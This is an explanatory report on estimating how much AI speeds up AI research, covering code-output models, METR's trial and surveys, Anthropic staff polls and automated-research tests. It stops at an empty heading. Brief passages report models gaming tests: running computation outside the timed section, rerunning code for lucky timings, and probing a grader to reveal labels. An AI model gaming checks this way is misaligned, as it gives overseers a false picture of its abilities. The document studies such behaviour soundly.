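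Demand for the resulting software has not kept up either. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and those of new Chrome extensions fell. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

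These results do not transfer directly to an AI company. A research group doesn't need app users, and a script that settles one question can be valuable without being released. The GitHub sample also includes many people who rarely code, and they gained the most. Working with an agent raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active, who probably resemble Anthropic's engineers more closely. Still, the results show that an eightfold rise in lines of code could come with only a small rise in finished work.

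### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

In July 2026, Kwa argued that the eightfold figure nevertheless implies a researcher uplift above 2. He starts with a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which research output is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β),

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else the researcher does, and β is the share of time she spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and leaves N unchanged, output rises by a factor of

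U = (M·C)^β × N^(1−β) / (C^β × N^(1−β)) = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or 2.83. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.22.

Cobb–Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, so researchers keep spending half their time coding. To allow other elasticities, Kwa uses the constant-elasticity formula from the previous section, which in his notation is

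U = (β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β))^(1/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity and g is the coding uplift. Anthropic hasn't published g. It has published M, which also depends on how much time people now spend coding. If they divide their time in the best way, the three quantities are related by M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). Setting M to 8 and β to 0.5 gives:

| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift U |
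|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. When code can easily replace other work, a given coding uplift is worth more, because researchers can move their time into coding. But that extra coding time also explains part of the eightfold increase, so the coding uplift must have been smaller. For elasticities near 1, Kwa shows that the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

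β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1).

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.39. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so raising σ by 1 changes U by about 2%. The terms nearly cancel only because M happens to be 8. Kwa still thinks total code output is a better starting point than coding uplift. If g were known to be 8 instead, the same formula would give an uplift of 2.2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5 at an elasticity of 2.

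He then drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally and divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes. He assumes that the two kinds are hard to substitute for each other and that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between the two, producing eight times as much code in total requires speedups of 22.6 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code. Researchers then produce about 12 times as much low-stakes code but only 4 times as much high-stakes code, and the uplift is 2.49. Raising the old share of low-stakes code from 30% to 90% lowers the uplift from 2.66 to 2.33.

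Correcting for verbosity as well cuts M from 8 to 4.4, and the mixed-code model then gives 1.84 to 2.08. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

### How far the assumptions carry the result

The estimate is not very sensitive to the elasticity, but it is sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was a third, the uplift would be 2, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If it was 70%, the uplift would be 4.3. The share could also differ between research staff and the other contributors in Anthropic's count.

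The result also depends on how much of the code is useful. With β at one half, an uplift of 2 requires four times as much useful code, so the result falls to 2 if half of the merged lines are padding or worthless. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, considers something like this plausible. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, he reckons the real increase in useful code is closer to 2.5 times, which would give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but he worries more than Kwa about which people the average covers.

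His worry has some force, because the formula has diminishing returns. In the earlier example, a tenth of engineers merge 62 times as much code and the rest merge twice as much. Applying the square root to each person separately gives an average uplift of 2.06, compared with 2.83 from applying it to the eightfold average increase.

Kwa's model also relies on the assumption that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. He admits this is dubious, since people may write more code because it has become more fun. One Anthropic employee quoted by Inc. Russia also described constant pressure from above to work fast and use Claude for every task. A commenter on Kwa's analysis says code output is easy to see and makes headlines inside and outside the company, so staff may feel rewarded for it even without a formal incentive.

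Kwa assumes that researchers use their time well and infers that code must substitute fairly easily for other work, with an elasticity of at least 0.5. Another commenter pointed out that someone who thinks code is a poor substitute would instead infer that researchers are writing too much of it.

Demirer and colleagues give some support to the second reading. They estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between the output of one stage of software production and the human effort at the next. With that elasticity in Kwa's formulas, getting eight times as much code would require coding to be about 270 times as fast and researchers to spend 1.5% of their time on it. But the two elasticities describe different pairs of inputs. Demirer and colleagues also fitted theirs to autocomplete tools and held human effort fixed at the later stages, whereas Kwa's researchers can move their time. Their result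 is a reason to doubt that substitution is easy at Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out easy substitution.

With the newer figure of 45, the uplift depends much more on the elasticity, because 45 is far from e². If every line still counted equally, Kwa's formulas would give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at an elasticity of 1 and 12.2 at an elasticity of 2. The uplift of 3.7 requires coding to be about 550 times as fast as before AI, and the uplift of 12.2 requires researchers to spend 96% of their time on coding. Cotra estimates that doubling overall AI progress needs an uplift of roughly four to nine, so the new count is compatible with uplifts below, within and above that range.

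## Asking researchers how much faster they are

Counts of merged code give only an uncertain estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers, because the speedup also depends on how researchers divide their time and how much of the code is useful. Researchers know more about both than outsiders do, so a company can also ask them how much AI helps. To answer, they have to guess how their work would have gone without it. In early 2025, METR compared such guesses with measured working times, and the guesses were badly wrong.

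### A trial that compared beliefs with the clock

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers chose the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change which tasks they took on.

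They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

To estimate the effect, METR fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. Including F corrects for differences in how hard the tasks were. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, which came out at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%. Tasks took longer when developers could use AI.

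| | Change in time with AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The tools date from early 2025, and the developers knew their code so well that AI could help them only a little. Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying the result to other settings or later models, and METR began a follow-up trial with newer tools in late 2025. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed matters more for surveys. After many hours of using AI on their own projects, they still believed it made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had slowed them to 0.84 times their speed without it. They therefore overstated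 their uplift by a factor of about 1.5.

The gap comes from developers misjudging how long tasks would have taken without AI, not from poor timekeeping. The developers reported their own working times, but METR also had screen recordings for many tasks. On those tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the self-reported times, so the developers' reports of how long tasks had taken were quite accurate.

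The developers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with it, though this difference is not statistically significant. But those who said AI had led them to widen their tasks were slowed down less than the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if the extra work explained the slowdown.

They were better at comparing tasks. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger where they expected less help. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that people can tell where AI helps most even when they misjudge how much it helps overall.

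### Why the developers felt faster

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliable output, and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. It is less clear why the developers didn't notice the slowdown, but the study offers some clues.

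People may mistake ease for speed. One developer said working with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. After the study, 69% of developers kept using Cursor, so they probably benefited from it in some way. But other developers noticed no difference in effort, so ease can't be the whole explanation.

When using AI, the developers also spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible on screen. In the recordings METR analysed, checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time and waiting for it took 4%. Someone who thinks of a task mainly as writing code could easily forget this time, and may forget failed attempts just as easily. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve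 a problem with AI before discarding the result and solving it by hand.

Finally, no developer did the same task twice, so none could compare the two times directly. The average developer completed only about 15 tasks, counting those done with AI and those done without. A 19% slowdown adds around 20 minutes to a typical task, which would be hard to notice from memory when the tasks' forecast lengths had a standard deviation of more than an hour. The developers' estimates after the study may therefore have been little more than their original expectations, which would explain why the estimates only moved from 24% to 20%.

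Even someone who judges her own speed correctly may miss the extra work it creates for her colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt more productive, but activity records showed that the time spent reviewing their pull requests was rising steeply. By May 2026, records from 22,000 developers showed lasting individual gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

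### Anthropic's staff polls

Anthropic has polled its staff repeatedly, and the typical answer has risen from 1.5x to 4x, though both the questions and the models changed between polls.

| Poll | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, 2025 | 132 | How much more they got done in the same time | +50% on average |
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 | Productivity uplift from the model | Median +100%, range +30% to +700% |
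| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | Output compared with having no AI models | Median 4x |

In the first of these, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff chose between bands such as getting "20-40% more done in the same time". The question was about the amount of work, not its value. According to Anthropic, staff spent slightly less time on each kind of task but produced considerably more. They used Claude in 60% of their work, and 27% of that assisted work would not otherwise have been done. If these shares apply to output, about 16% of what staff produced was extra. Leaving it out would reduce the gain from 50% to about 26%.

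The polls in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, so one answer can change the mean a lot. (A system card is the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks.) The mean for Opus 4.6 was +152%, but if one of the 16 answers was +700%, the mean of the other 15 was about +115%. The median is less sensitive to extremes but still imprecise. Even if the 16 respondents were a random sample of the staff, a 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest.

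Anthropic nevertheless relied mainly on this survey of 16 people for its conclusion that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. It did so because most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

First answers to such questions can be unreliable. Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview, a newer model that staff were already using, could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, because that happened with the previous model.

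The March 2026 poll is larger and more precisely worded. It covered 130 people from across the research teams, and METR says it was conducted on Slack, a workplace chat service. Respondents were asked to compare working with AI models to having none, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic reports a median answer of about 4x. It expects the true figure to have been "somewhat lower", since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases, and it cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate their gains.

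Anthropic doesn't say how much lower, and the 2025 trial doesn't provide a reliable estimate. If the research staff overstated their uplift by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers, the true figure would be 2.7. But the developers' error can also be expressed as 39 percentage points of working time. Staff who report an uplift of 4 believe their work takes 25% of the time it would take without AI. Adding 39 points makes this 64%, an uplift of only 1.6. Neither correction has much support, because the trial involved different people, tools and tasks.

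The amount of merged code also suggests a lower uplift than the poll's figure of 4. In Kwa's simplest model, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 2.8 if coding was half the job before AI. For the uplift to be 4, coding must have been two-thirds of the job, or AI must have helped a lot with the rest. The eightfold figure is for the quarter after the poll and counts every line as equally useful, so the gap between the poll's figure and the model's was probably larger at the time of the poll.

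The wording excludes new kinds of projects but not new tasks within a project. A researcher who now builds an interactive chart for every experiment could count all those charts as output. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now that they have AI, which would make their answers closer to new-task uplift and therefore too high.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that the 4x figure could mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead fit four hours of work into every hour. The author says that a true uplift of this size would lead him to expect much more powerful AI far sooner, but he finds it unclear whether Anthropic means this.

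Anthropic has also found that its staff overrated some individual results. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic only checked claims of success, so it would not have noticed contributions that staff had underrated.

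### Four questions about the same work

METR designed its own survey to separate speed from value. Between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers answered it. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, with 129 people, and there were also 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed something. One question was about speed and three were about value:

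- **Speed:** how much longer would your tasks have taken without AI?
- **Months:** how many months without AI would you have needed to produce work as valuable as last month's?
- **Fraction:** what fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?
- **Copies:** if your team replaced you with people just like you but without AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"

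Someone with perfect knowledge of her own productivity could still give different answers to these questions. The engineer in METR's earlier example, for whom AI makes pull requests five times as fast, would answer as follows:

| Question | Her answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | New-task uplift |
| Months | 2.24 | Value uplift, in time |
| Fraction | 45% (1/2.24) | Value uplift, as a share of the current value |
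| Copies | 2.24 or more | Parallel uplift |

The number of copies should be higher if people working in parallel get in one another's way. For instance, if n copies produced only n^0.8 times as much as one, the team would need 2.7 copies of her. The speed question is also ambiguous, since she would answer 1.67 if she thought about the tasks she did before AI.

The median answer to the speed question was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x. METR had expected the speed answers to be higher because Cadillac tasks inflate time savings.

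The gap was smaller than METR expected. Its researchers had imagined, for example, academics who now build small websites that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. If an academic spends a tenth of her week this way and AI makes no difference to the rest, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without AI. But the website might add almost nothing to the value of her research. METR also has the impression that people often think about speed even when asked about something else. If so, their answers about value are probably also too high.

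The answers to the three value questions did not match METR's predictions. METR had designed the months and fraction questions so that one answer would be roughly the inverse of the other, but the results differed noticeably from that. It also expected a clearly higher number from the copies question than from the months question, but did not get one. The medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x, which is the difference between saying that 70% of the value would have remained without AI and saying 50%. Few people could judge that fraction so finely, so differences of this size between surveys are weak evidence of whether AI has become more useful.

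### How far to trust the answers

METR removed only the ten responses with many contradictory or impossible answers. The remaining answers were moderately correlated across the value questions. This makes random answering less likely, but it doesn't rule out an error that shifts all of a person's answers in the same direction.

The survey respondents' memories suggest that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In March 2026, their median estimate of their value uplift was 2x. They recalled 1.3x for March 2025 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's trial believed they had at the time, when the trial measured a slowdown. The respondents were different people doing different work, so some may really have gained 30%. Still, another year of using AI doesn't seem to have made people more sceptical about those early gains.

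METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. They know about the earlier trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. AI may also be less useful for their work, or they may have fewer chances to switch to tasks where it helps a lot. METR weakly favours the first explanation but can't rule out the others.

The highest answers did not hold up well. In seven responses, at least two of the value measures were 10x or more, and METR looked at these in detail:

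- For two people, METR could examine public work they had done with AI, and it is confident that both overstated the gain in value.
- Two others described abilities that did not match METR's experience of what AI agents can do.
- One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspects that this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.
- The last two gave too little information to judge.

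These seven cases show why a mean can mislead and why a poll should collect enough detail for someone to check the largest claims. Because they were chosen for their extreme answers, they can't show how accurate the other 342 answers are.

As another check, METR asked people what they would give up to keep using AI. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary to keep access for that month, which suggests that they find AI very useful. But METR had to rely on Claude's estimates of respondents' salaries, some respondents named more than their whole salary, and no one actually had to pay. Also, much of the value AI adds to employees' work goes to their employer.

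The sample may be unrepresentative too. METR found many respondents through GitHub, X and its own networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. People who agree to take a long survey about AI may be unusually interested in AI or have unusual experiences with it.

### The case for surveys, and how to improve them

Surveys are cheap and can cover every kind of work, and companies can easily run them internally. METR paid about 70% of its respondents an average of $200 each, or roughly $49,000 in total. In the 2025 trial, METR paid developers $150 an hour, so the 246 tasks alone would have cost around $74,000, for only 16 people. Trials may also become more expensive as AI improves, because the tasks people do without it take relatively longer. Surveys can also cover questions that trials can't, such as what people find AI most useful for.

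It isn't clear how much surveys overstate uplift in general. METR notes that they tend to give higher estimates than experiments do, but most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later. Part of the difference could therefore be real improvement in AI. METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that collected both beliefs and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

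METR mainly advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to define value carefully. This removes one known source of exaggeration, but respondents find value harder to think about than time. METR also recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, about the gains of the people they oversee. These managers and staff are closer to decisions about AI spending and may be less attached to their own impressions. But expertise alone does not ensure an accurate estimate. The economists and machine learning researchers who forecast the 2025 trial's result were further off than the developers who took part, although the forecasters knew the developers' work only from a description.

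METR wants to repeat its survey with the same people. This would let it compare their predictions for 2027 with what they report that year, and use answers given at the time instead of memories of earlier years. Repetition could also make the trend more reliable than any single figure. If a person always overstates her uplift by the same factor, that factor cancels when she compares one year with the next. The developers in the trial could tell which tasks AI helped with most, which gives some reason to think that people's comparisons are more accurate than their absolute estimates. The method would fail if the size of the error changed with each new model, for example because better models increased how easy work feels more than they increased productivity.

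A more demanding proposal is to act on respondents' answers about giving up AI. Some respondents, chosen at random, would lose access for a month and receive the payment they had named. Respondents would therefore have a reason to think carefully about what AI is worth to them, and those who lost access would learn what a month of work without it is like. METR would also ask employers what payment they would require, since employers receive much of the benefit, and ask employees how much they would need to be paid to give up other tools that help them work.

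## Speedup multiples that depend on the starting code

Unlike surveys, a test on a fixed task doesn't rely on people's judgment of their own work, because software can time the result and check that it is correct. Anthropic runs such a test whenever it releases a model, and the score rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. That is far above the 4x that Anthropic's research staff reported for their own output, but it measures the speedup of a program rather than of a researcher.

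### The training-code test

Claude receives working code that trains a small language model on a CPU, and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites part of the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic sets the goal and the checks in advance and describes the test as a miniature research loop. The score is the running time of the starting code divided by that of the final code, so cutting the time from 100 seconds to 25 scores 4x.

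The system cards for successive models give these average scores:

| Model | Date | Average speedup | Running time at that speedup, from a 100-second start | Gain on the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.99 | 33.4 seconds | – |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.53 | 6.0 seconds | 5.5 times |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34 | 2.9 seconds | 2.1 times |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.91 | 1.9 seconds | 1.5 times |

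The score for Opus 4.6 comes from a second run, because Anthropic found that a bug had limited the model to a fifth of its context window. Anthropic also reports 16.53x for Sonnet 4.6, the same score as Opus 4.5. But it says that Sonnet 4.6 performed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so one of these statements is probably a mistake.

Averaging multiples gives a lot of weight to the best attempts. Suppose one attempt ends at 2x and another at 102x. The average is 52x, but running both final programs is only 3.9x faster than running the starting code twice. The problem disappears if all attempts reach similar multiples.

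A model can also use tricks to score better on a timed test. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved nearly all the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the score. In ordinary use, the same model once finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky timing. The best timing was only 1.4% faster than the typical one, so this kind of luck can't explain a 52-fold gain.

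The 4x figure for people comes from an expert's reference solution, which Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of human effort. Opus 4 fell short of 4x on average, while Opus 4.5 reached four times that speedup and Mythos Preview 13 times. Anthropic concludes that Claude went "from super helpful to superhuman in under a year" at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment.

### Headroom

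The speedup multiple depends on how slow the starting code is. Suppose Claude's final program runs in 1 second. If the starting code took 100 seconds, the score is 100x. If the starting code had already been tuned to run in 4 seconds, the same final program would score only 4x. The scores differ only because the slower starting code left more room for improvement, or headroom.

Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its June 2026 essay that the speedup depends heavily on headroom and should not be taken for a real-world training speedup. It was less cautious in the Claude 4 system card, where it wrote that the task "directly measures potential for accelerating language model training pipelines".

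Real training code probably leaves much less room for speedup. A company that spends heavily on training has good reason to remove the easy waste before a large run. Large runs also spend some of their time moving data between many specialised chips, a problem that doesn't arise when training a small model on a CPU.

Multiples also vary widely from task to task. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude speeds up a kernel, a short piece of code that carries out one of the heavy calculations inside a model. Opus 4, which averaged 3x on the training code, reached 73x on the kernel in its best run. Part of the gap comes from comparing an average with a best run. But Anthropic also estimates that a 4x speedup represents about one hour of human work on the kernel, compared with four to eight hours on the training code.

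Headroom also affects tests of judgment. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore doesn't show that Claude usually has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim it does.

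### Comparing two contestants

Anthropic advises readers to ignore the absolute multiple and compare models with each other, or with the human, on the same task. This helps because the starting time cancels. Let T₀ be the running time of the starting code, and let T_A and T_B be the running times of the programs that contestants A and B end up with. Their multiples are

M_A = T₀/T_A and M_B = T₀/T_B,

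so the ratio between them is

M_A/M_B = (T₀/T_A) / (T₀/T_B) = T_B/T_A.

If A's program takes 1 second and B's takes 13, their speedups are 52x and 4x when the starting code takes 52 seconds, and 26x and 2x when it takes 26 seconds. A's speedup is 13 times B's in both cases because the starting time, T₀, cancels out of the ratio. It also cancels when each contestant's score is an average speedup over several attempts, since every attempt has the same T₀.

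By this measure, Mythos Preview's programs run about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's and 13 times as fast as the expert's, which is strong evidence of progress on this task.

The cancellation does assume that each contestant would end up with the same program whatever the starting code, which is doubtful when time is short. Someone who spends six of her eight hours removing obvious waste would get further if the starting code were already clean. The possible speedup is also limited. If the fastest possible version would score 60x, the next model could beat Mythos Preview by at most 16%, however much more capable it was. Anthropic says the task has an extremely high skill ceiling, so this limit may still be far away.

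The time budgets may also have been unequal. The human figure is for four to eight hours of work, and Anthropic's essay gives no matching figure for Claude. A person with a week might do far better than 4x. For the kernel task, Anthropic estimates what people would achieve with more time:

| Human effort | Speedup | Running time from a 100-second start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4x | 25 seconds |
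| 8 hours | 200x | 0.5 seconds |
| 40 hours | 300x | 0.33 seconds |

The kernel gets 50 times faster from the second to the eighth hour, but only 1.5 times faster over the next 32 hours. If people's progress on the training code after the first day resembles the early hours on the kernel, one more day could be enough to catch up with Claude. They might never reach 52x if it resembles the later hours.

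These estimates also show that a ratio of program speeds doesn't measure uplift. A 300x kernel is 1.5 times as fast as a 200x kernel but represents five times as much human work. Mythos Preview reached 399x, which is beyond the speedup estimated to take a person 40 hours, so the uplift could be very large if a person only has to start the model and check the result. But if no one would otherwise have spent 40 hours on that kernel, the gain in value is smaller, as with Cadillac tasks. For the training code, Anthropic gives only one human reference point, so the 52x speedup can't be converted into hours.

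The ranking of the models may also depend on the task. Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as Opus 4.5 on the training code, but it reached only 190x on the kernel, compared with 252x for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 reached 427x with an experimental version of its scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools. Anthropic took this as a sign that the tools had limited the score more than the model had.

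People also remain ahead on some tasks. Mythos Preview's compiler for an unfamiliar programming language passed 77% of the complex tests, below the 90% that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work.

### How a large gain shrinks in a full training run

Even a genuine 52x gain does little for a training run if it applies to a small part of it. Suppose a run takes 100 hours, and Claude makes a step that accounts for five of those hours 52 times faster. The five hours shrink to about six minutes, so the run now takes 95.1 hours, which makes it

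1/(0.95 + 0.05/52) = 1.052

times as fast, a gain of about 5%. By Amdahl's law, removing the step altogether would give only 1.053.

If a person had made the same step four times faster, the run would take 96.25 hours. Claude's code for the step is 13 times as fast as the person's, but it makes the whole run only about 1% shorter than the person's code would. If the step took half the run instead, the gap would be larger, with the run becoming 1.96 times as fast with Claude's code and 1.6 times as fast with the person's. The test doesn't measure how a real training run divides its time, so it can't show which case is closer to reality.

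A faster run also saves computing time more than researchers' time. The company can use the saved compute for other experiments, which speeds up research, but in the same way that buying more chips would.

### A score with a floor and a ceiling

Some tests avoid an arbitrary starting point by measuring how far a method gets between two meaningful reference points. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of how to use a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

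In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chat responses was better. The floor is the accuracy of the weak model, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels. A method's score is the share of the gap it recovers:

(accuracy with the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 64.6% would score 0.23 and one that reached 79.4% would score 0.97. Two human researchers achieved the first score, and the Claude agents achieved the second.

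A careless choice of starting code can't inflate this kind of score, but the score doesn't show how large the gap is. Recovering 97% of a two-point gap scores the same as recovering 97% of a twenty-point gap. Ratios can also mislead, because the same result can be described as the agents recovering 4.2 times as much of the gap as the researchers, or as the researchers leaving 26 times as much of it unrecovered.

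The comparison was also uneven. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine copies of Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents started with the researchers' code, were free to invent new methods, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. We can't infer from the result what people could have achieved on the same terms.

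The researchers also gave the agents some help by assigning each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.7.

Unlimited scoring also let the agents learn about the test itself. Some tried many random seeds (numbers that determine the randomness in training) and kept the one that scored best. Others changed a single answer and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and found that limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the test. But even without cheating,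 repeated scoring can fit a method to the quirks of one dataset.

Results on new data are therefore more informative. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while most of the methods the researchers had tuned recovered about 20%. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up, it had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test. The method that recovered 97% may therefore never have been tried on the production systems. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the larger model's own judgments poorly, since they tried only one simple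 way of doing so.

Methods transferred better in a follow-up project, where Anthropic's automated researchers worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had used to develop them. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the 28 human participants had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their submissions after seeing results, whereas the agents could test and revise theirs. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method for deception performed 20% better than the best human proposal. This lead is much smaller than 85% to 20%, so the two comparisons probably use different scales or different human results.

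All these tests share a selection effect because they only include tasks that a program can grade. AI agents can improve quickly on such tasks by repeatedly trying something and checking the score. Anthropic says it chose the weak-supervision problem because that problem is unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems have no such clear measure of success.

Outside testers raised the same concern about a task they gave Mythos Preview. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 found only two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test these four insights. But they cautioned that the task had a clear goal and fast feedback, which many research tasks lack. Even so, the model was overconfident in its conclusions and judged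 its own ideas poorly.

Anthropic originally used its research tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, reasoning that a model could hardly be accelerating research if it failed them. But passing them doesn't show that a model can accelerate research. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on nearly all of the tests, yet Anthropic judged from everyday use that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

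## Randomised trials, and what happens when people refuse to work without AI

Measuring how much faster AI makes a person, rather than a program, requires timing people at work with and without it. A randomised trial does this, so nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's first trial, which used tools from early 2025, gave a clear result. Its second, which began in August 2025, did not, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

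### What a coin flip achieves

Suppose a developer uses AI on some of her tasks and not on others. If she tends to use it on the easy ones, those tasks will take less time even if AI makes no difference. If a coin flip decides which tasks she uses AI for, the two groups of tasks are alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to record. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) likewise justifies randomising people on the grounds that any difference in results then comes from the treatment and not from pre-existing differences.

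METR randomises tasks instead of people. Each developer works under both conditions, so differences between fast and slow developers largely cancel. Let T₁ be the time a task would take with AI allowed and T₀ the time it would take without. Only one of these ever happens, but because the coin flip has nothing to do with the task, the difference

(average of log T for tasks with AI) − (average of log T for tasks without AI)

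is an estimate of the average of log(T₁/T₀) across all the tasks in the trial. This average gives every task the same weight, however long it is. It also covers only the tasks that developers submit. A coin flip can't make those tasks resemble the ones they keep back.

A trial can find that AI speeds people up or slows them down. METR's first trial found a slowdown. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the word "uplift" because it presupposes the direction of the effect.

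### The results of the second trial

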